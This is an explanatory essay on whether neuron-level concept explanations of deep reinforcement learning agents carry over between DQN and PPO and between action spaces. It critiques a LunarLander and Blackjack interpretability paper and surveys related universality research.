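# Do explanations of single neurons carry over between reinforcement learning algorithms and action spaces?

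## Background: two ways to train an agent, and what is inside it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many thousands of attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such networks can play video games and steer simulated robots, but training produces a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the agent took a particular action at a particular moment.

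Some interpretability research studies a network one neuron at a time, looking for a description of the situations in which each neuron becomes active. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) does this for agents trained with two quite different methods, DQN and PPO. Whether a description from one agent should hold in the other depends partly on what each method trains a network to do, which is easiest to see in a task that both kinds of agent had to learn.

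### The task: LunarLander

In LunarLander, a spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and the agent must land it on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). The official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, defines the state (what the agent observes at one moment) as eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt angle, rotation speed, and two yes-or-no values for whether the left and right legs touch the ground.

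The action space is the set of actions available to the agent, and LunarLander has two versions. In the discrete version, the agent picks one of four actions at each step: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. In the continuous version, it sends two numbers between −1 and 1. The first controls the main engine, which stays off below 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power from 0 to 1. The second controls the side engines. The left one fires below −0.5, the right one fires above 0.5, and neither fires in between. Unlike a discrete agent, a continuous agent can therefore vary engine power and fire the main engine and a side engine in the same step.

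The value of this extra freedom is less obvious. According to the documentation, the task has discrete actions because of Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory which implies that the best plan runs the engine at full throttle or not at all.

After every step the simulator returns a reward. The reward goes up as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and it goes down as the craft tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, or when the simulator cuts it off after 1,000 steps. The reward for the last step is −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen, and +100 if it comes to rest. A total of 200 points counts as a solution.

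The agent is trained to maximise reward over the whole attempt, not only at the next step. It therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step.

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the 100 points for coming to rest count as about 37 when the landing is 100 steps away, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.37.

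A policy is the agent's rule for behaving, which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) defines as a map from states to probabilities over actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A craft hanging upright and slow just above the pad has a high V. A craft falling fast has a lower V, and the Q-value of firing its main engine is probably well above that of doing nothing.

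### DQN: learn the values, then pick the highest

DQN (deep Q-network) is a value-based method. The network learns to estimate the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for video games. The network takes only the state as input and outputs one estimate, called a Q-value, for each possible action. For LunarLander, the input is eight numbers and the output is four Q-values. Training repeats the following loop.

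1. The agent computes the Q-values for the current state and takes the action with the highest one, which is the greedy choice. With a small probability ε it takes a random action instead, so that it keeps exploring. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it there.
2. It stores what happened (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory. In the Atari experiments this memory held the last million frames.
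3. It draws a small random batch of old experiences from the memory.
4. For each of them it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent there. If the episode ended at that step, the target is just r.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly so as to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.

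As an example of step 4, suppose the lander fired its main engine, the reward was 1.0, and the four estimates for the next state are 42, 40, 50 and 45. The target is 1.0 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the network's current estimate for firing the main engine is 48, the update pushes that output upwards. This experience doesn't directly correct the other three outputs, but they may change too because they depend on the same hidden layers.

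The target includes the network's own estimate, so it changes whenever the network's weights change. To keep the target steadier, later versions of DQN use a second copy of the network, called the target network. This copy supplies the maximum in step 4, and its weights stay fixed except when the current weights are copied into it every set number of steps (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*).

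The replay memory addresses a different problem. Successive moments of one flight are similar, so a network that learns from them in order trains on unbalanced data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Its new data then come mostly from the left side of the screen, which can feed back into what it learns next. Sampling at random from a large memory mixes the experiences of many earlier policies and makes the training data more balanced.

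### PPO: change the probabilities directly

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method. The network that acts, the actor, outputs action probabilities. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out well and lowers the probability of those that turned out badly. A second estimator, the critic, estimates V(s), the baseline for judging those outcomes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

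First the agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps, sampling each action from the probabilities. Then it computes an advantage for each step, which estimates how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average in that state. The building block is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the critic valued the state at 50 before the action and 52 after it, and the reward was 1.0, then δ = 1.0 + 0.99 × 52 − 50 = 2.48. The positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic estimated. PPO usually adds the δ of the following steps, with weights that shrink at each step, so that an action also gets credit for its later effects.

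The update comes next. PPO goes over the same batch several times, and without a brake this can change the policy so much that performance collapses. The brake works on the ratio ρ between the new probability of an action and the probability it had when the agent collected the data. For an action with advantage A, training maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip cuts ρ off at the two limits. (This ε has nothing to do with DQN's exploration rate; a typical value is 0.2.) Say the agent fired the main engine with probability 0.25 and the advantage was +2.48. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.30. From there on the objective is flat, and this experience gives no further push. Had the advantage been negative, the push downwards would stop at 0.20. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of a good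 action has dropped to 0.15, clipping does not apply, and the full correction remains.

After these passes, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* calls this on-policy learning, because all the data come from the latest version of the policy. DQN learns off-policy, from a memory that includes steps from much earlier in training. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists settings for simulated robots in which a batch is 2,048 steps and PPO passes over it ten times.

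The critic trains alongside the actor by reducing the squared error between its estimates and the returns. After training, the actor can fly the lander without it. In one common design, the actor and critic share their hidden layers and split only at the output, so both training signals shape the same neurons. In the other, they are two separate networks, each with its own hidden layers. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks in their continuous control experiments. According to the ICLR Blog Track, the official PPO code shares layers by default but uses separate networks for continuous control. "The neurons of a PPO agent" can therefore mean the actor's, the critic's, or neurons that serve both.

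### What comes out at the end

The last layer of each network has to fit its training method and its action space. For LunarLander the options look like this.

| Network | Outputs | Meaning | From output to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, discrete | 4 Q-values | Estimated return of each action, in points | Take the action with the highest value |
| PPO actor, discrete | 4 logits | Unnormalised scores, one per action | Convert to probabilities, then sample |
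| PPO actor, continuous | 2 means, plus 2 spreads | Centre and width of a bell curve for each throttle number | Sample each number, then clip it to between −1 and 1 |
| PPO critic, either version | 1 value | Estimated return from this state | None |

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 0, 1, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08. The agent would fire its main engine in roughly six out of ten such moments, whereas a DQN agent that ranked the actions the same way would fire it every time, except when exploring at random.

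For continuous actions, PPO samples from a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean the network computes from the state. In the official code, the standard deviation is a separate trainable number for each dimension of the action and does not depend on the state. It is stored as a logarithm that starts at 0, so the standard deviation starts at 1. The last layer starts with very small weights, so the initial means are close to 0. A fresh LunarLander agent with these settings would have its main engine off about half the time, and about a third of its samples would fall outside the permitted range. Those samples are clipped before they reach the simulator, but the training data keep the original values.

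Standard DQN has no row for continuous actions because it needs one output unit per action, and there are infinitely many actions between −1 and 1. Giving the network the action as an extra input would solve this problem, but both the greedy choice and the target in step 4 would still require the maximum over all actions. Finding that maximum among four actions only requires comparing four numbers, but over a continuous range it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, which Lillicrap and colleagues judged too slow to be practical with large networks.

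One can divide the range into a grid, but the number of actions grows quickly. A robot arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. In LunarLander, two throttle values with five settings each give only 25. Lillicrap and colleagues instead trained an actor to output the action that the Q-network rates highest, a method they named DDPG. PPO needs neither method and runs on both versions of the task with only the output layer changed.

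### Hidden layers, neurons and activations

The hidden layers lie between the input and the output, and each consists of units called neurons. A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each of the eight state variables by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A neuron in the second hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the first layer. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given state.

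The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Mnih and colleagues used it in the first DQN. PPO networks for control tasks often use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1.

An invented neuron might have weight 2 on each of the two leg contacts, weight 0 on every other input, and a bias of −3. Its sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 with both legs on the ground, −1 with one leg down, and −3 in the air. After ReLU the activations are 1, 0 and 0, so the neuron is on exactly when both legs touch the ground. With tanh they would be about 0.76, −0.76 and −1.00, so the neuron would still be positive only when both legs touch the ground. Trained neurons are rarely this simple, since they usually have some weight on every input.

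These networks are small by modern AI standards. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs has 4,996 weights and biases. Jiang and colleagues used fully connected layers of 64 units for the DQN network and for PPO's actor and critic, and they examined the second hidden layer. One neuron in their discrete LunarLander agent has the value 4.00 in one state and −4.48 in another. ReLU cannot output negative numbers and tanh only outputs numbers between −1 and 1, so these values are presumably the sums before the non-linear function. This makes no difference to whether a neuron counts as on, with zero as the dividing line, because both functions give a positive output exactly when the sum is positive.

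A narrow explanation of a neuron describes, in terms a person understands, which states activate it, such as "both legs touch the ground". A fuller explanation also describes how the neuron's activation affects the action the agent then takes.

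## The published claim and the labelling method behind it

Jiang and colleagues produce explanations of the narrow kind automatically. For each neuron, a search program looks for the logical formula that best fits the states in which the neuron is on, and this formula becomes the neuron's label. In the first of two versions of their preprint, from February 2025, they briefly claim that a PPO agent gave results like those from DQN. The later version replaces "Interpretability" with "Explanations" in the title, builds the labels from a different vocabulary (the set of basic statements available for labels), and omits the PPO agent.

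### Origins in image recognition

The approach comes from research on networks that classify photographs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a large collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest. They then measured how well those locations overlapped with each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, and labelled the neuron with the concept that overlapped most. They counted the neuron as a detector for that concept if the overlap was above 0.04.

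A single word often describes a neuron poorly, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In one example, the best single label for a neuron is "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-term formula raises the overlap to 0.17 and shows that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. Across the layer, the mean overlap rose from 0.059 with one term to 0.099 with ten.

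Mu and Andreas also labelled neurons in a language network, and the reinforcement learning work uses most of the same settings. They counted a neuron as on when its activation was above zero, used 10,000 examples, kept ten candidate formulas at each stage of the search, and ignored neurons that were on in fewer than 5% of the examples.

### How a neuron gets its label

In reinforcement learning, states take the place of images. The first version of the method has five steps.

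1. The researchers write the vocabulary by hand. Each entry is an atomic concept, a yes-or-no statement about a state. For a continuous variable, the statement is that its value lies in a certain interval, so "low altitude" might mean a vertical position between 0 and 0.5.
2. They collect 10,000 states and record each neuron's activation in every one of them.
3. They cut the activations at zero. A neuron is on in a state if its activation is positive, and off otherwise.
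4. They set aside neurons that are on in 5% of the states or fewer, because such neurons are dead or nearly so.
5. For every remaining neuron, they search for the formula of at most five terms with the highest Jaccard score.

The Jaccard score is the same overlap measure that the image researchers used, under another name:

J = (states where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of the two holds)

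A score of 1 means the neuron is on exactly when the formula is true, and a score of 0 means the neuron is never on when the formula is true. The following invented example has ten LunarLander states and a vocabulary of two concepts, one for each leg.

| State | Activation | Neuron on? | Left leg down? | Right leg down? | Both down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
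| 3 | 1.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | −0.4 | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | −0.9 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | −0.6 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | −2.2 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | −1.5 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | −3.0 | no | no | no | no |

The neuron and "left leg down" are both on in three states (1, 2 and 3), and at least one of them is on in six (1 to 6), so the score is 3/6 = 0.50. "Right leg down" gets 3/5 = 0.60. "Left leg down AND right leg down" gets 3/4 = 0.75, and replacing AND with OR gives 3/7, or about 0.43. The neuron's label is therefore "left leg down AND right leg down", which has the highest score.

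The neuron and this label agree in nine of the ten states, but both are off in six of those nine, and the Jaccard score excludes those six. Excluding them is useful for neurons that are rarely on. A formula that is never true would agree with this neuron in six of the ten states, but its Jaccard score would be 0.

A threshold of zero ignores how strongly the neuron responds. State 4, with an activation of 0.3, counts as much as state 1, with 3.1. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude state 4 and raise the score to 1.00. Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each neuron so that every neuron was on equally often. With a common threshold of zero, one neuron may be on in 6% of the states and another in 90%.

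Two concepts give only a handful of formulas, but the number grows quickly as concepts are added. The later version of the paper has 26 atomic concepts for LunarLander. If a formula joins five different concepts in sequence, with AND or OR at each join and an optional NOT on each concept, there are about 4 billion ways to write one. Many of these are equivalent, but scoring them all for every neuron would take a long time.

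Jiang and colleagues use beam search instead. The search starts from the atomic concepts, joins each pair with AND and with OR, and negates each concept. It keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas (a beam width of 10), extends only those in the same way, and again keeps the best ten, repeating until it reaches the length limit. With 26 concepts, each round after the first has about 530 candidates.

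This shortcut can discard a formula early on that would have become the best one after another term was added. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) makes this point about the whole family of methods, and estimates that an exhaustive search in the setting of Mu and Andreas would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. In a comparison between agents, two neurons with nearly the same behaviour can therefore end up with different formulas because the two searches discarded different candidates.

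The vocabulary limits the labels more than the search does. Mu and Andreas found an image neuron that responds to vertical rails, but their image collection had no concept for them, so the neuron's label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Similarly, if a neuron in a lander's network tracks whether the craft can still brake in time, which depends on height and speed together, a vocabulary of single-variable intervals can only approximate it.

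### A neuron from the Blackjack agent

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to two tasks, LunarLander and the card game Blackjack. The Blackjack agent observes the sum of its own cards, the dealer's visible card, and whether it holds an ace that it can count as 11. It can hit (take another card) or stick (stop).

Neuron 28 of the DQN agent has the label "the sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21", with a Jaccard score of 0.92. This means that the neuron is on and the sum is between 17 and 21 in 92% of the states where at least one of the two is true. It makes sense for the agent to detect these hands, since another card would probably take them over 21.

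The neuron's output weights, 0.37 for the Q-value of sticking and 0.16 for that of hitting, fit this reading. With a hand of 20 against a dealer's 9, its activation is 2.04, so it adds about 0.75 to the estimate for sticking and 0.33 to that for hitting. This moves the agent towards sticking, although other neurons also contribute to both estimates.

This label uses all five permitted terms, one for each sum. So does the label of neuron 13, "the sum is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10", which has a score of 0.79. A neuron that was also on at 16 would need a sixth term, which the search could not add. The sums a label includes may therefore depend on the length limit as well as on the neuron.

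### The claim about PPO

All of this concerns DQN agents with discrete actions. In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also trained a PPO agent on LunarLander with continuous actions. They report that it "yielded similar interpretable structures" and infer that their method is robust.

Readers can't check the comparison because the paper shows no neuron from the PPO agent, no formula, no Jaccard score and no count of matching labels. It also doesn't specify whether the neurons belonged to the actor or the critic. "Similar" could mean that the same formulas turned up in both agents, that the scores were about equally high, or only that the labels involved the same sort of thing, such as altitude and leg contact. The first version also claims that its perturbation tests, in which the researchers change the state and watch the neuron and the action, worked with continuous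 actions, but all the cases it shows have discrete actions.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the algorithm and the action space together, using DQN only with discrete actions and PPO only with continuous ones. This would hardly matter if the two agents had exactly the same labels, because neither change would have made a visible difference, unless the two effects cancelled out. But "similar" leaves room for differences, and comparing these two agents can't show which change caused them. PPO also runs on the discrete version of the task, so a third agent using PPO with discrete actions would have helped.

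Even with full results, similar labels alone would not show that the method is robust. A good labelling method should give similar labels to agents that work alike and different labels to agents that don't. One pair of agents with similar labels is evidence only that the method meets the first requirement, and only if someone has shown independently that the two agents work alike. Otherwise the similarity might come from the labelling procedure. Both agents fly the same craft, and if their labels come from the same short list of hand-written concepts, the labels are likely to be somewhat similar whatever the networks have learned.

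Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 neurons and replaced each neuron with a random mixture of all of them (mathematically, a rotation). The rest of the network can undo the mixing, so the rotated network produces exactly the same outputs as before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. Their method can therefore detect a difference in how networks arrange information among their neurons, even when the networks behave identically.

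That result is a reason to take label comparisons seriously, since two agents that behave alike need not have similar labels. A well-documented match between DQN and PPO would be a real finding. Jiang and colleagues published only one sentence about a match, so the evidence is weak.

### The later version

The main change in the later version is the vocabulary of concepts. The first version's conclusion acknowledges that people designed the concepts by hand. In the later version, Jiang and colleagues describe hand-written concepts as subjective and often inconsistent with the control logic the agent has learned. They replace these with concepts from value-sensitive concept induction, which divides each continuous variable into intervals according to the agent's estimate of how good each state is. For a DQN agent, this estimate, V(s), is its highest Q-value in that state.

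The procedure looks for the cut that best separates states with high values from states with low ones. For a possible cut τ, it computes the variance reduction:

VR(τ) = Var(V) − [ (n_L/n) × Var(V_L) + (n_R/n) × Var(V_R) ]

Var(V) is the variance of the value estimates over all n states. V_L and V_R are the estimates for the n_L states up to the cut and the n_R states above it. Suppose there are four states at altitudes 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, and the agent values them at 80, 80, 40 and 40. The overall variance is 400. A cut at 0.6 leaves no variance on either side, so the reduction is 400. A cut at 0.2 leaves 80, 40 and 40 on the upper side, with a variance of about 356. Three of the four states are on that side, so the weighted variance is about 267 and the reduction is about 133. The procedure therefore picks the cut at 0.6, then repeats the search within each part.

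Adding intervals never worsens the fit to the value estimates, so the number of intervals has to be limited some other way. Jiang and colleagues replaced each state's value with the average of its interval and measured the squared error for different numbers of intervals, K. The error fell steeply up to K = 4 and only slowly after that, so they used four intervals for each of the six continuous variables. These 24 intervals and the two leg contacts make up the 26 concepts.

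Some of the cuts are easy to interpret. Vertical velocity has cuts at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07, and the paper calls the four intervals fast descent, slow descent, stable hovering and ascent. Others are not what a person would choose. Rotation speed has cuts at 0.00, 0.004 and 0.09 radians per second, so one concept covers a band only 0.004 wide in a variable that runs from −5 to 5.

The labels vary in the same way. Neuron 19 has the label "left leg down AND right leg down" with a score of 0.984, and this label is hard to dispute. Neuron 41 has a five-term formula with an even higher score, 0.999, and Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a detector of "high-energy" states, in which the craft is high up or moving fast. But the formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the horizontal velocity is between −0.34 and 0.48. A craft hovering almost still just above the pad meets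 that condition, so the verbal summary misdescribes the formula, even though the formula fits the neuron very well.

The altitude bands have a smaller problem of the same kind. In the list of cuts, the top band starts at 1.37, but in the discussion of neurons 41 and 9 it starts at 0.91. Anyone who compared two agents by such summaries instead of the formulas and cut points could easily find similarities that aren't there.

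The later version reports only DQN agents. It drops the PPO experiment and the claim about similar structures without explanation. It describes its experiments as covering "both continuous and discrete environments", but "continuous" here refers to LunarLander's state variables, and the actions are discrete in both tasks. Some neurons also have different labels from those in the first version.

The method still allows for PPO. For agents with an actor and a critic, Jiang and colleagues specify that the critic's value estimate should guide the cuts. The actor's neurons would then get labels in a vocabulary derived from the critic, which may be a separate network.

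Comparing agents would also be harder than with the old vocabulary. In the published DQN agent, the concept X₄ means a horizontal position above 0.23. Another agent with different value estimates might have its last cut at 0.40. Neurons labelled X₄ in the two agents would then respond to different regions, and neurons that respond to the same region could have different labels. Hand-written concepts avoid this problem because they mean the same thing for every agent, although they may suit one agent better than another.

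Network size also affects the scores. Jiang and colleagues tried networks of several widths and depths, all of which solved the task, and found that the mean Jaccard score fell steadily as the layers got wider, which is partly why they chose three layers of 64 neurons. They suggest that wider networks spread the same knowledge over more neurons. Two agents that land equally well can therefore differ in how well formulas fit their neurons, even if they learned with the same algorithm and actions.

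## What it would mean for an explanation to carry over

Suppose a researcher has labelled the neurons of one lander agent and wants to know whether the labels help her understand another agent that learned the same task with a different algorithm. Carrying over could mean at least five different things, from the method working on both agents to the agents having matching neurons that do the same job. Most of these can be true while others are false, so evidence for one shouldn't count as evidence for the rest.

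Here the researcher trains two agents from scratch on the same task and asks whether a description of one is also true of the other. In transfer learning, by contrast, engineers take a trained network's weights and train them further on a new task, and they succeed if the new network learns faster or performs better. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked for matching neurons in separately trained language models. They mention that such matches would help with transfer learning, but they don't test this.

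### Five claims

For all five claims, we assume that the researcher records one hidden layer of agent A and one of agent B in the same 10,000 states and builds all labels from the same vocabulary with the same cut points.

| Claim | Definition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Good labels | In each agent, at least half of the neurons have a label with a Jaccard score of 0.8 or more | An agent in which fewer than half do |
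| Same concepts | Each label occurs on the same share of neurons in both agents, give or take the usual difference between two random seeds | A label on 6 of A's 60 neurons and on none of B's, if different seeds never produce such a gap |
| Paired neurons | The neurons of A and B pair off with none left over, and partners have the same activation in every state, apart from a fixed positive scaling factor | A neuron in A with no such partner in B |
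| Shared information | Whatever a weighted sum of A's neurons can predict about the state, a weighted sum of B's can predict equally well, and the reverse | A quantity, such as height, that one can read from A's layer but not from B's |
| Same effect | The neurons pair off, and changing two partners by corresponding amounts in the same state changes both agents' actions in the same way | A pair in which switching off the neuron changes A's action but not B's |

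The cutoffs for good labels (half of the neurons, a score of 0.8) are arbitrary, but researchers have to set them before seeing the results.

No two real networks will have perfectly paired neurons, so researchers count the neurons that have a close enough match. Nandan and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly mixed version of the same layer. They called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. At the last checkpoint they examined, 5.7% of neurons were universal. The figure was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6, so a percentage of matching neurons is hard to interpret without the cutoff.

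They also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons did. This shows that the universal neurons matter within each model, but not that partner neurons in different models have the same effect, because both can be important and still push the output in different directions.

Shared information is probably easy to find in LunarLander, because each single-variable concept comes from one of eight input numbers, and a layer of 64 neurons has plenty of room to keep all eight. Finding it would not show how each layer arranges the states. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports that a DQN and a PPO network learned different symmetries of the same maze task, even though the networks differed only in their output parts. Such a result counts against any claim that the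 two layers treat the same states as similar, but a weighted sum might still recover the same facts from both.

When agents have different action spaces, the researcher also has to define what counts as the same effect. If A picks actions from a list and B sends throttle values, the researcher first has to translate both into common terms, such as whether the main engine fires.

### Which claims follow from which

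Two agents whose neurons have the same effect have paired neurons by definition. Agents with paired neurons also have the same concepts, because a neuron's label depends only on the states in which it is on, and paired neurons are on in the same states. They also have shared information, because a weighted sum can undo the scaling between paired neurons. Five pairs of hypothetical agents are enough to provide counterexamples to every other implication.

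| Agents A and B | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| A's neurons respond only to leg contact and B's only to altitude bands, all with perfect scores | Good labels | The other four claims |
| Each has a single neuron, labelled "low altitude". A's activation grows as the craft sinks, while B's is the same at every low altitude | Good labels, same concepts | Paired neurons, shared information, same effect |
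| B is an exact copy of A. All their neurons respond to whether the craft can still brake in time, which no formula in the vocabulary fits | Same concepts, paired neurons, shared information, same effect | Good labels |
| A has one neuron for horizontal position and one for horizontal velocity. B has one for their sum and one for their difference | Shared information | The other four claims |
| Each has a neuron that is on when the craft is right of the pad. In A it lowers the value estimate, and in B it fires a side engine | Good labels, same concepts, paired neurons, shared information | Same effect |

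The two "right of the pad" neurons are the most important case for explaining behaviour. Suppose each neuron's activation is 1 when the craft is right of the pad and 0 otherwise. In A, a DQN agent, the neuron has an output weight of −5 on each of the four Q-values. When it is on, the estimated value of the state drops by 5, but the ranking of the actions is unchanged, so the agent's choice stays the same. In B, a PPO agent, the neuron has a weight of 1 on the logit for a side engine and 0 on the others. If the rest of the network leaves all four logits at 0, the agent fires that engine with probability 0.25 when the neuron is off and 0.48 when it is on. The same label fits both neurons perfectly, but only B's neuron affects which action the agent takes.

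B has all of A's information, since half the sum of B's two activations is the position and half their difference is the velocity. But if position and velocity vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1, and the vocabulary has only "right of the pad" and "moving right", the best label for B's sum neuron is "right of the pad OR moving right", with a score of 0.67. A's two neurons match the single concepts perfectly. These agents are less artificial than they look. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes the same relation between language models that differ only in their random seed. Their features line up only after a rotation, the kind of mixing that Bau and colleagues applied on purpose.

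According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), single neurons in language models often respond to several concepts that people see as unrelated. Mixed neurons like these make it more likely that two networks could hold the same concepts but group them differently within single neurons.

With imperfect scores, even a shared label can mislead. If two neurons have scores J₁ and J₂ with the same formula, the Jaccard score between the neurons themselves is at least

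J₁ + J₂ − 1

Two neurons that both score 0.98 with "both legs down" must therefore overlap by at least 0.96. If both score 0.75, the minimum overlap is 0.50. For example, the formula might be true in 60 states, with each neuron on in 45 of them and both on in 30. If both score 0.50, the neurons may never be on together. Matching labels are good evidence of matching on-and-off patterns when the scores are high but weak evidence when they are moderate, so a comparison that lists labels without scores is hard to judge.

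Correlation has the opposite problem, because two perfectly correlated neurons can have different labels. Suppose two neurons each add up the two leg contacts (1 if down, 0 if not), one with a bias of −1.5 and the other with a bias of −0.5. The second neuron's sum is always exactly 1 higher, so the correlation is perfect. But the first sum is above a threshold of zero only when both legs are down, so its label is "left leg down AND right leg down", while the second is above zero when at least one leg is down, so its label has OR instead. Neuron 19 in the DQN agent of Jiang and colleagues has the OR label in the first version of their paper and the AND label in the later one. A small shift in bias or a retrained network could cause such a change, and the published figures don't settle which it was.

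### A robust method and similar agents

Jiang and colleagues concluded from their PPO agent that their method is robust and that networks tend to break down the landing task in similar ways, whatever the algorithm and the type of action. The first conclusion is about the method and the second is about the agents, and matching labels support either one only if we already know that the other is true.

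A match is weaker evidence that two agents work alike if the method often reports matches between agents that work differently. Suppose two agents have a 50% chance of being alike before they are compared, and the method reports a match for 95% of pairs that are alike. A match raises that chance to only 51% if the method also reports matches for 90% of pairs that differ, but to 83% if it reports them for 20% of those pairs. Estimating this false match rate requires running the method on agents that are known to differ.

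### Weak and strong universality

Interpretability researchers call similarity between separately trained networks universality. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) split the idea into two hypotheses. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits (a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation). Under weak universality, all models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

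Chughtai and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In one version, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must find the single reordering that has the same result as doing one after the other. According to their analysis, the networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with every possible answer. Several sets of matrices work for this. They found this algorithm every time across seven groups and two network designs. But on the five-object task, networks trained with 50 different random seeds varied in which sets of matrices they used and how many. They took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

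The difference matters a great deal for neuron labels. Weak universality implies none of the five claims, since two agents can follow the same broad plan using entirely different features. Strong universality comes closer, but it doesn't guarantee paired neurons, because agents can share features without representing each one in a single neuron.

Later work on the same task shows how an explanation can fit every network and still be wrong. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, the neurons sort the reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put a given object in a given place. Most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well.

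An experiment distinguished the coset account from the matrix account. In the coset account, a neuron's sum is zero when the answer belongs to a certain set and positive or negative otherwise. ReLU discards the negative values, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. Stander and colleagues made this change. Accuracy stayed perfect and the error measure fell, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

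Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both earlier explanations missed part of the structure. They also test explanations without relying on agreement between networks, by turning each explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. For the five-object task, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Their explanation may be incomplete for the other 55%, even though it was built for the same task and design.

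Researchers also make the opposite mistake and report a difference that comes from their method. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that networks with different attention mechanisms learn two distinct circuits, called Clock and Pizza, for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed trained networks from that work. They grouped all neurons that respond at the same frequency and examined each group as a whole, rather than interpreting neurons singly. In both kinds of network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group, and the activations formed the same disc. A third design, which receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together, needed four directions and gave a different shape. The match between Clock and Pizza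 is more convincing because the same analysis revealed a difference in the third design.

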